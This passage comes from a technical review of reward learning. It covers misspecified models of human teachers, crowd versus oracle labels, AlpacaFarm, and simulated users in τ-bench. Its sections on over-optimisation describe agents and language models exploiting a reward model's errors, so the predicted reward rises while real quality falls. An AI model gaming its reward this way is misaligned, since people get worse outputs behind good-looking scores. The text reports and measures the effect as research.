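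These gains depend on the learner having the right model of the demonstrator. Suppose a person in the grid looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the lower reward, and walks to it. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the upper reward can't be much better. In the driving task and a set of randomly generated problems, Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more damage than the irrationality itself. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial beliefs. But a learner that knew the type of irrationality, even without its exact strength, often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

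No people took part in these experiments, so they show what is possible but not how informative real people's mistakes are. A practical check is whether the assumed model predicts people's behaviour on a task where the reward is known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that a model that fails this check can't correctly recover an unknown reward from behaviour.

A rational teacher is also not an upper limit when the feedback is comparisons. Suppose clips A, B and C are worth 6, 5 and 0. An oracle prefers A to B and B to C, and would give the same answers if B were worth 1. B's value matters if the agent must choose between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, which is worth 3 on average. A teacher with β = 1 reveals B's value through its mistakes, because it prefers A to B 73% of the time if B is worth 5, and 99% of the time if B is worth 1. The learner needs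 many labels to measure these rates, and it must have the right model of the mistakes. The benefit of short-sighted planning is less likely to carry over to comparisons, because a person who compares two finished clips doesn't have to plan.

### How reward error grows with model error

No model will ever fit people exactly, so the practical question is how much harm a small mismatch can do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a pessimistic and an optimistic answer for learning from demonstrations. They measure the mismatch as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and those the learner assumes.

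The pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any dataset and any level of mismatch, however small, there is a possible person who fits the assumed model that closely but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the squared width of the range of possible reward parameters, so it is unbounded if the range is. To prove this, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves as assumed except for a strong attraction to tiny ranges of actions around the ones in the dataset. These ranges are so narrow that the overall mismatch stays small, but they contain every action the learner sees. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and that seems right.

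The optimistic theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[ D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi) \big]$$

where θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the learner's estimate, π* is the person's policy and π̃ is the assumed one. The mismatch on the right is an average over the states the person visits. The squared error is therefore at most proportional to the mismatch. If c = 0.5 and the mismatch is 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.4, and halving the mismatch halves this limit.

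The theorem assumes that a single reward function fits the data best. This is often false because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. It also assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, this means that as a parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Even a sensible person with no strange biases can therefore violate this assumption.

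They also bound the mismatch for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. For a short-sighted person, the limit is

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ* and γ̃ are the true and assumed discount factors. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it comes to 500. By comparison, a person who always took an action to which the model gave a 1% chance would differ from it by only 4.6.

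The experiments are therefore more reassuring than the formula. In three gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error stayed small when the mismatch was small. For the human test, ten people played Lunar Lander, often misjudging gravity and crashing before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. As they moved the learner's assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily.

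This is an easy test in several ways. The learner had to infer only one number, the imitation merged ten people into one, and each new human model was a blend that moved straight towards the right answer. Real improvements to a model may fix one bias while leaving another. A small reward error also doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, because some environments magnify such errors, as Hong and colleagues point out.

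Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but lead to opposite actions, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same one. They instead use a measure that is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. By this measure, any error in the learner's assumption about the person's discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of errors about how actions change the world, but errors about β do no harm.

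The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function over states and actions, so there is always one for which a tiny mistake has serious consequences. They acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these results, and Hong and colleagues' experiments do restrict them, describing the reward function with a single number. Most preference-based algorithms use a neural network as the reward model, which is far less restrictive.

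Some of the optimistic result should still hold for comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the Bradley-Terry model is log-concave in the weights, and strongly so on average if the comparisons cover enough different features. This satisfies the half of the assumption that concerns the learner, but not the half that concerns the person. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a related result for comparisons, in which the learner's mistaken beliefs about hidden states add an explicit term to the reward error. The result about β also holds, since a wrong β only rescales the learned reward. Errors about the discount factor matter less if people judge a clip by its total reward, but could matter again if they judge it by regret, which depends on future returns.

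### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. A customer notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the customer considered both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The customer may have chosen perfectly rationally from the options they noticed.

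Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations of a route across a grid with patches of lava. The table shows how much return the learner lost, on average, by having the wrong list of options instead of the right one.

| The learner's list of options | Who had the best option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the person's | Both | 0.04 |
| Longer than the person's | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Both | −0.001 |
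| Longer than the person's | Only the learner's list | 0.23 |
| Partly different | Only the learner's list | 2.06 |

A negative loss means the mistake happened to help. The large loss in the last row arises when the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list. In one case, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the learner's list was shorter and had less lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava. The average of 2.06 comes from 24 trials with a standard deviation of 6.4 and a median of zero, so its exact size means little, but it is clear how the learner comes to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

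This problem mostly disappears with comparisons, because the experimenter chooses the two clips and so knows the person's options. It can return if an annotator watches only one clip, or if the interface has no button for the answer they would have given. It is more serious for corrections and live advice, where the person chooses from everything they could have said or done, and the learner has to guess what that includes.

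## Checking simulated feedback against human feedback

Experiments are needed to show how much harm a wrong model of the teacher does in practice. Researchers can train the same algorithm twice, once on labels from people and once on labels from a simulated teacher. If the two agents earn similar returns, simulated labels were a good substitute for human labels with that algorithm. But choosing between algorithms also requires knowing whether the one that does best with simulated labels still does best with human labels. Few studies have tested this, and their results differ.

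### The first comparison, on robots and Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared labels from humans with labels from an oracle teacher. On eight simulated robotics tasks, they trained some agents with 700 human labels and others with 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels. The human labels were typically slightly less effective, ranging from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels.

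Ant, *Enduro* and *Qbert* were exceptions to this pattern. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did significantly better than simulated ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which apparently helped the agent more than the reward function's simple bonus for staying upright. In *Enduro*, a racing game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent outscored one trained on the game's actual score. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

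The instructions probably made people judge more like the oracle than ordinary users would. Christiano and colleagues listed what counted as good behaviour in each task and told people to judge only what they saw in the clip. For Atari, they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation. An oracle teacher also counts only what happens within the clip, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that asking people about immediate outcomes shifts their choices in that direction. Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty for large torques from the robots' reward functions, because people can't see torque in a video. These choices were sensible for training a robot, but they favour the oracle in the comparison. There was also only one human run per task, so small differences between the two kinds of label mean little.

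### Fifty people for every pair of clips

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a much larger comparison of human feedback with feedback from an oracle teacher. Their tasks were to make the two-legged Walker robot stand, walk and run. They recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries through an internal crowdsourcing platform. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the participants gave about 280,000 answers in total.

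Each agent explored for 10,000 steps without feedback and then received ten rounds of labels, one every 20,000 steps. Training continued without new labels from step 190,000 to step 500,000. In each round, people saw 200 pairs of clips and could prefer either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs for which most people couldn't tell and gave the reward model a random 100 of the rest. The learning algorithm was a version of PEBBLE whose reward model also learns how the robot's movements unfold.

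The table shows the normalised return, averaged over each stage of training and over ten runs.

| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last feedback round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last feedback round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The source of the labels made almost no difference until the last round. After that round, agents trained on the oracle's labels were ahead on all three tasks, by a wide margin on standing. The ten runs with human labels used different random subsets of the same crowd's answers, so they don't show how much the result would vary with another crowd.

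The first round is the cleanest comparison, because the agents were identical up to that point and both teachers labelled the same clips. Later, each agent's behaviour depended on the labels it had received, so the teachers were judging different clips. After one round of labels and 20,000 more steps of training, the human labels were ahead:

| Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
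| Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

A score of 1.01 means that the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But that agent has also learned very little after 30,000 steps, especially on the hardest task, so a robot with a score near 1 may still be unable to run.

Metcalf and colleagues think human labels did better in this round because people often called ties, whereas the oracle never did. Early clips mostly show a robot flailing, so one clip is rarely much better than another. This explanation fits the good results Lee and colleagues got on Quadruped with the Equal teacher.

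In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Human ties count as mismatches because the oracle never gave a tie. Running had the fewest matching labels but also the smallest difference in return, and Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two teachers can disagree often and still produce similar agents. Their conclusion may be true, but running is a weak example of it if neither agent could run yet.

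### Why the agents trained by people fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people give less useful guidance once the robot's behaviour is close to the target. Yet people agreed with each other more as training went on, whereas we would expect more disagreement or more ties if they simply couldn't tell the late clips apart. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. On the standing task, where the agents trained by people fell furthest behind, people agreed strongly on most pairs by the eighth round, and ties kept getting rarer. Metcalf and colleagues take the rising agreement as a sign that the comparisons were getting easier.

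Careless mistakes are also an unlikely explanation, since they would mostly cancel out over 50 answers. It seems more likely that people shared a preference that differed from the reward function. For example, they might accept a slightly crouched robot as standing, while the reward function gives it a low score.

Keeping only the pairs that people agreed on didn't help either. In the first round, agents trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for a random 100. They scored slightly higher only on running. The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks. People probably agree most on obvious pairs, which are less useful for training the reward model than a mixture.

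The scores also favour the oracle, because Metcalf and colleagues measured every agent with the reward function that had produced the oracle's labels. The crowd saw only a short description of each task. The result for standing, 0.61 with human labels against 0.96 with the oracle's, shows that human labels did not recover this reward function, but not that people would consider the resulting robot worse at standing. To test that, the researchers could have shown videos of both agents to new people and asked which one stood better. The need for such a test is clearest on the walking task, where the agent trained on human labels ran, with both feet leaving the ground at once, and still scored 0.80.

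Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated teachers to develop and compare methods, and that conclusions from such experiments probably carry over to people until the final round of feedback. But they tested only one learning algorithm, so they could not check whether simulated and human teachers rank algorithms the same way. Suppose a second algorithm had scored 0.90 on standing with oracle labels and 0.70 with human labels. The first algorithm would then have scored higher with oracle labels but lower with human labels, and the study does not rule out such a reversal.

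### Six methods trained on crowd labels and oracle labels

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) published results in *Uni-RLHF* that can be used to check rankings from simulated feedback against rankings from human feedback. They hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to compare clips from existing recordings. They tested three offline reinforcement learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC), which train an agent only on recordings, without letting it try out its own actions. They ran each algorithm with two kinds of reward model, a simple one that scores each step separately and a transformer that takes earlier steps into account.

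The table gives average scores over nine locomotion datasets, six maze datasets and nine datasets in which a robot hand manipulates objects. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The paper uses "Oracle" for an agent trained directly on the task's reward, and "ST" (script teacher) for what this table calls oracle labels.

| Method | Locomotion, oracle labels | Locomotion, crowd labels | Maze, oracle labels | Maze, crowd labels | Hand, oracle labels | Hand, crowd labels |
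|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple | 73.7 | 73.3 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.1 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| CQL, simple | 50.9 | 50.1 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 | 45.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC, simple | 74.8 | 51.9 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

On the maze and hand tasks, IQL ranks first, CQL second and TD3BC last with both oracle and crowd labels. Switching labels changes only the order of the two reward models for the same algorithm. On locomotion, TD3BC with the simple reward model ranks first of the six combinations with oracle labels but fifth with crowd labels. A researcher who tested TD3BC with oracle labels would choose the simple reward model because it leads the other by 11 points, but with crowd labels it trails by 20 points.

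Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For these six methods it is 0.94 on the hand tasks, 0.89 on the mazes and only 0.37 on locomotion. Each score comes from three runs, and some vary widely between runs. On one Walker dataset, TD3BC with the simple reward model and crowd labels scored 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59.1. But on another it scored 26.3 ± 13.5 with crowd labels and 86.0 ± 1.5 with oracle labels, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

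Crowd labels sometimes produced better results than oracle labels. They gave a higher average score on all five Atari games that Yuan and colleagues tested, although the difference was tiny on *Pong* and *Enduro*. On *Breakout*, the score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with oracle labels. On *Qbert*, where human labels had failed in 2017, the score was about 11,300 with crowd labels and 8,200 with oracle labels. Crowd labels therefore did better on the same game scores that the oracle used to choose its labels. In a driving simulator, the car completed a left turn 70% of the time with crowd labels and 52% with oracle labels.

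To help these workers judge the clips as experts would, the researchers gave them five examples with explanations to study. The researchers also discarded labels that did not meet an accuracy threshold on a set of expert answers. In a trial on the left-turn task, these measures raised agreement with the expert labels to 98%. Labels from an unfiltered crowd might differ more from the oracle's, and the differences would not necessarily be useful.

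Yuan and colleagues also used real people to compare ways of choosing queries, which is rare. With 100 crowd labels on a hopping task, choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed gave a score of 63.3, compared with 42.8 for random pairs. Lee and colleagues had found a similar advantage on Quadruped with simulated teachers. The hopping task is safer evidence than the maze in the same experiment, because two of the three maze scores appear elsewhere in the paper as results of different set-ups.

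### AlpacaFarm and the ranking of language-model methods

For language models, Dubois and colleagues directly tested whether rankings carry over from simulated to human feedback. They simulated 13 annotators by prompting three OpenAI models of the time, with five prompts for GPT-4 and four each for ChatGPT and Davinci003. The prompts varied in format and in the examples they included, and two asked GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. For training, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Without this noise, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person.

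Dubois and colleagues then trained some versions of LLaMA 7B, a small language model, on simulated feedback and others on 10,000 comparisons by crowdworkers. The simulated annotators judged the first group, and people judged the second. Each model's score was its win rate, the percentage of its answers that the judges preferred to Davinci003's. The table shows the systems that the team trained and evaluated both ways.

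| System | How it uses feedback | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trains the model to earn reward from the reward model | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | Writes 1,024 answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | Trains the model on answers selected in this way | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | Not at all | 39.2 | 40.7 |
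| Supervised, 10,000 examples | Not at all | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | Trains the model on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human results. This figure includes four models that the team did not train, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so for those models only the judge differed between the two sets of results. They were also easy to rank, with simulated win rates ranging from 11% to 79%. Without them, the correlation across the six systems in the table is 0.94. Two of the six used no feedback, so the evidence that rankings of feedback methods carry over from simulated to human feedback comes from four methods that finished in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

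The human evaluation also left out two methods that had done poorly during development. This saved money, but it meant the study could not have discovered a method that does badly in simulation and well with people. A researcher who uses a simulator to decide what to test on people risks missing such methods.

The simulated annotators reversed the human ranking of two pairs of systems. People preferred the model trained on 10,000 examples to the one trained on 52,000, and PPO to ChatGPT, whereas the simulated annotators gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61.4% and PPO 46.8%. Dubois and colleagues don't consider these major mistakes, since nobody would expect a small LLaMA model to be much better than ChatGPT. But that means doubting the human ranking, which was supposed to be the standard. A better defence is that the human win rates were close. The two supervised models differ by 3.6 points with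 a standard error of about 2.4, and PPO and ChatGPT by only 2.2 points.

Length may also have helped PPO against ChatGPT, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. A shared bias like this makes the human and simulated rankings more alike, whether or not the longer answers are better.

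The best settings did not carry over from simulated to human feedback as well as the ranking did. PPO includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one, and the researchers chose a penalty ten times as strong for human feedback as for simulated feedback (0.02 against 0.002). A method tuned in simulation will probably need to be tuned again for human feedback.

### Over-optimisation and the role of label noise

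Language models can exploit a reward model's mistakes, as Ibarz and colleagues' game-playing agents did. In this problem, called over-optimisation, the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Dubois and colleagues observed it with human feedback, where win rates rose and then declined during training. They saw the same pattern with their noisy pool of simulated annotators, but not with a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave consistent answers.

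That GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as the whole pool did, so agreement on individual comparisons did not reveal the problem. A researcher who relied on the prompt would have concluded that training can safely continue much longer than it can, and that best-of-1024 is much better than PPO, although people ranked PPO higher.

A single human answer differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues removed one source of variation at a time and found that most of the over-optimisation came from the random flips. Using thirteen different annotators without flips did not produce it.

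The researchers tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that led to over-optimisation. The simulator reproduces this effect because they adjusted it to do so. The result shows that random flips can have a similar effect on training to people's errors, but not that people's errors resemble random flips.

The noisy annotators were also bad teachers. When people judged the models, the best PPO model trained on the noisy pool had a win rate of 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%. PPO trained on the single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, and PPO trained on human labels reached 55%. A simulated teacher can therefore help predict how methods will perform with people and still be the wrong choice for training a model that people will use.

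### A gold reward model in place of people

Over-optimisation can also occur without label noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied it using a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one, so it was an oracle teacher with a neural network as the ground-truth reward. The researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

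The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the labels contained no mistakes. Gao and colleagues found formulas that describe the curve. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}, \qquad D_{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would usually write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is not the rationality constant. The first term is the gain from choosing answers with a higher proxy score, and the second is the growing loss from exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more than that would make the result worse.

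The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β log d in place of βd. Larger proxies and more training labels led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

This is consistent with AlpacaFarm. Over-optimisation requires a reward model that is wrong in some places, and label noise is only one possible cause of those errors. AlpacaFarm suggests that a reward model can easily copy a single consistent GPT-4 annotator. In the gold experiments, the proxy had at most half as many parameters as the model it had to copy, and sometimes 2,000 times fewer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same set-up, notes that researchers usually choose a much larger gold model so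 that its preferences are hard to copy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also uses a much larger gold model.

Even a large gold model gives each answer a single fixed score, whereas people change their minds and disagree with each other. The gold model is also a reward model, so a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes, and the gold score would rise. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the gold score that training could reach at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. It might also depend on the teacher, since such a penalty could protect against flaws in the gold model that only people would notice.

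### Human checks in recent papers

Metcalf and colleagues complained that earlier papers tested human feedback only on their own new method, and this still happens. Luu and colleagues (2026) trained their method on human labels for seven datasets and got an average score of 75.5, compared with 78.6 with scripted labels. Most scores barely changed, but on one Walker dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The researchers list no results for rival methods with human labels, so the comparison can't show whether the new method would keep its lead. Two of the seven datasets also have identical scores and standard deviations with scripted labels, which may be a copying error.

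Studies that compare several methods still tend to rely on simulated feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares its method with four others on six robot tasks, using ratings and preferences generated from the reward function. All the methods receive the same number of labels, but a person has to watch one clip to give a rating and two to give a preference. With human teachers, the preference-based methods would therefore require about twice as much viewing. Simulated teachers don't watch clips, so the results don't show this difference unless the researchers point it out, as they do here.

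Even a test with real people may not be independent of the reward function. In the user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total reward above the video, as a tiebreaker for difficult pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had shown that displaying this number makes people more likely to choose the clip with the higher reward. Most of the volunteers still sometimes preferred the clip with the lower reward, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

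Language-model researchers now compare human and simulated feedback by cost as well as quality. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents. For a general helpfulness task, $1,000 would buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At every budget up to $1,000, models trained on synthetic data did at least as well as models trained on human data. With $13,000 worth of human data, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than they had with any amount of synthetic data tested, but none did so on summarisation.

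The scores came from another language model, so the comparison may favour synthetic data, just as Metcalf and colleagues' scores favoured the oracle. Banerjee and colleagues checked this model's choices against those of two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the model's choices matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, and the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, the two authors agreed on only 60% of comparisons, so their choices were a weak standard for checking the model. The synthetic data also contained conversations and answers written by a language model, so the results reflect more than the difference in labels.

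Human datasets also differed from each other. One widely used source of human preferences gave substantially worse results than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted it to relevant subjects. A simulated teacher that matches one group of annotators may therefore be a poor substitute for another group.

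## Evaluating agents with language models as users

Unlike a simulated annotator, which judges existing text, a user simulator writes half of the conversation, so its habits also affect how hard the agent's job is. For example, if the simulated customer explains everything in the first message, the agent never has to work out what is missing.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read or change a database of orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer, following a task instruction that the agent can't see.

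In one task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with an RGB backlight, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent has to learn this from the conversation, find the order, check the shop's stock, and make the right exchange.

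At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent that exchanges the thermostat correctly but chooses the wrong keyboard scores 0.

This kind of scoring requires each task to have a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues revised the instructions until only one was possible. As a result, the simulated customer has a preference for every situation, while real customers often decide what they want after hearing the options. This ideal user, who is cooperative and patient and has complete preferences, differs from the ideal teacher in preference learning, who never makes an error. Language models don't always match the ideal either, and Yao and colleagues traced some failed conversations to the user's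 instructions rather than the agent.

The benchmark also measures reliability, with a score called pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c out of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of 21%. The customer's wording varies between attempts, but the same model writes it from the same instruction, so a high pass^k doesn't show that the agent is reliable with different kinds of people.

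### One agent, several customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is about ten tasks, or roughly three standard errors, so it is probably not just chance, although each rate comes from only three runs. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was better at playing a customer or had seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

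They then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers had run every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%).

With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated success rate on the same 18 tasks is 50% by construction, so the overall difference is about five points. The 67% to 76% above is not comparable, because the 18 tasks include a much larger share of hard ones.

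Averages can hide errors in opposite directions, so Seshadri and colleagues also report an expected calibration error. They group the tasks by difficulty and average the gaps between human and simulated success:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\big|\,s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\,\big|$$

Here s_i is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level, and M is the number of levels, in this case six. The error would be zero if the agent had the same success rate with simulated and real customers at every level. For US participants it was 15.1 percentage points, and more than half of that came from two levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer.

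### What sorting by simulated success builds in

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the agent look worse than it is on the hardest tasks and better than it is on moderately difficult ones. Part of the first finding arises because they used the same five runs to group the tasks by difficulty and to measure the simulated success rate. An agent that can solve a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs in about a third of cases. Because a success rate of zero can't fall, a second test would tend to give a higher rate even with the same simulated customer.

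The size of this drift depends on the agent's true success rates, which nobody knows. If they were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would succeed 14% of the time on a second test, and tasks with five successes would succeed 86% of the time. A perfect simulator would then have a calibration error of nearly 9 points. If some tasks are impossible for the agent, the drift is smaller. If most tasks are easy for it, as the results on the full set suggest, the success rates of the groups with few successes would rise further.

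Drift does not explain the second finding, which looks more like a real overestimate. Under the same assumption, tasks in the 60% group would succeed 57% of the time on a second test, far above the 39.0% that the agent achieved with people. But the group contained only three tasks, so a single task on which people did very badly could produce the whole gap.

The researchers also asked the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty group, which they interpret as sensitivity to the prompt. But if true success rates were spread evenly, repeating the five runs with the original prompt would also move about 11 of the 18 tasks. The result is therefore better evidence that five runs are too few to classify a task reliably than that politeness affects difficulty.

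### Differences between groups of users

The most robust finding is that the agent succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Drift can't cause these gaps, because both groups did tasks from the same set and the success rates come only from human conversations.

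The calibration error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points against 11.7. This is partly because their success rate was lower. The simulated success rate averaged 50%, and a group with a much lower rate will usually be further from it. The researchers recruited Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and White speakers of the other dialect, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Among people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the agent's success rate ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no significant differences between countries.

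The human success rate may also differ from what a shop would see. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the human failures to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the human users may have misread an instruction or left out a request, which people are less likely to do when they are making their own requests. The study also removed personality cues from the instructions, such as a line describing Rossi as detail-oriented, so its customers had less defined personalities than those in the original benchmark.

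### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three human conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

To measure how closely a model resembles people, they created the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100:

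| Component | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation and repetition |
| Information | How much detail the user gives, and how early |
| Clarification | Signs of doubt or certainty, questions and pushback |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate with the model and with people |
| Ratings | The model's and people's answers to a survey about the same conversations |

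For the first four, a program counts features of the user's messages. If a feature has the value M for the model and H for people, its score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

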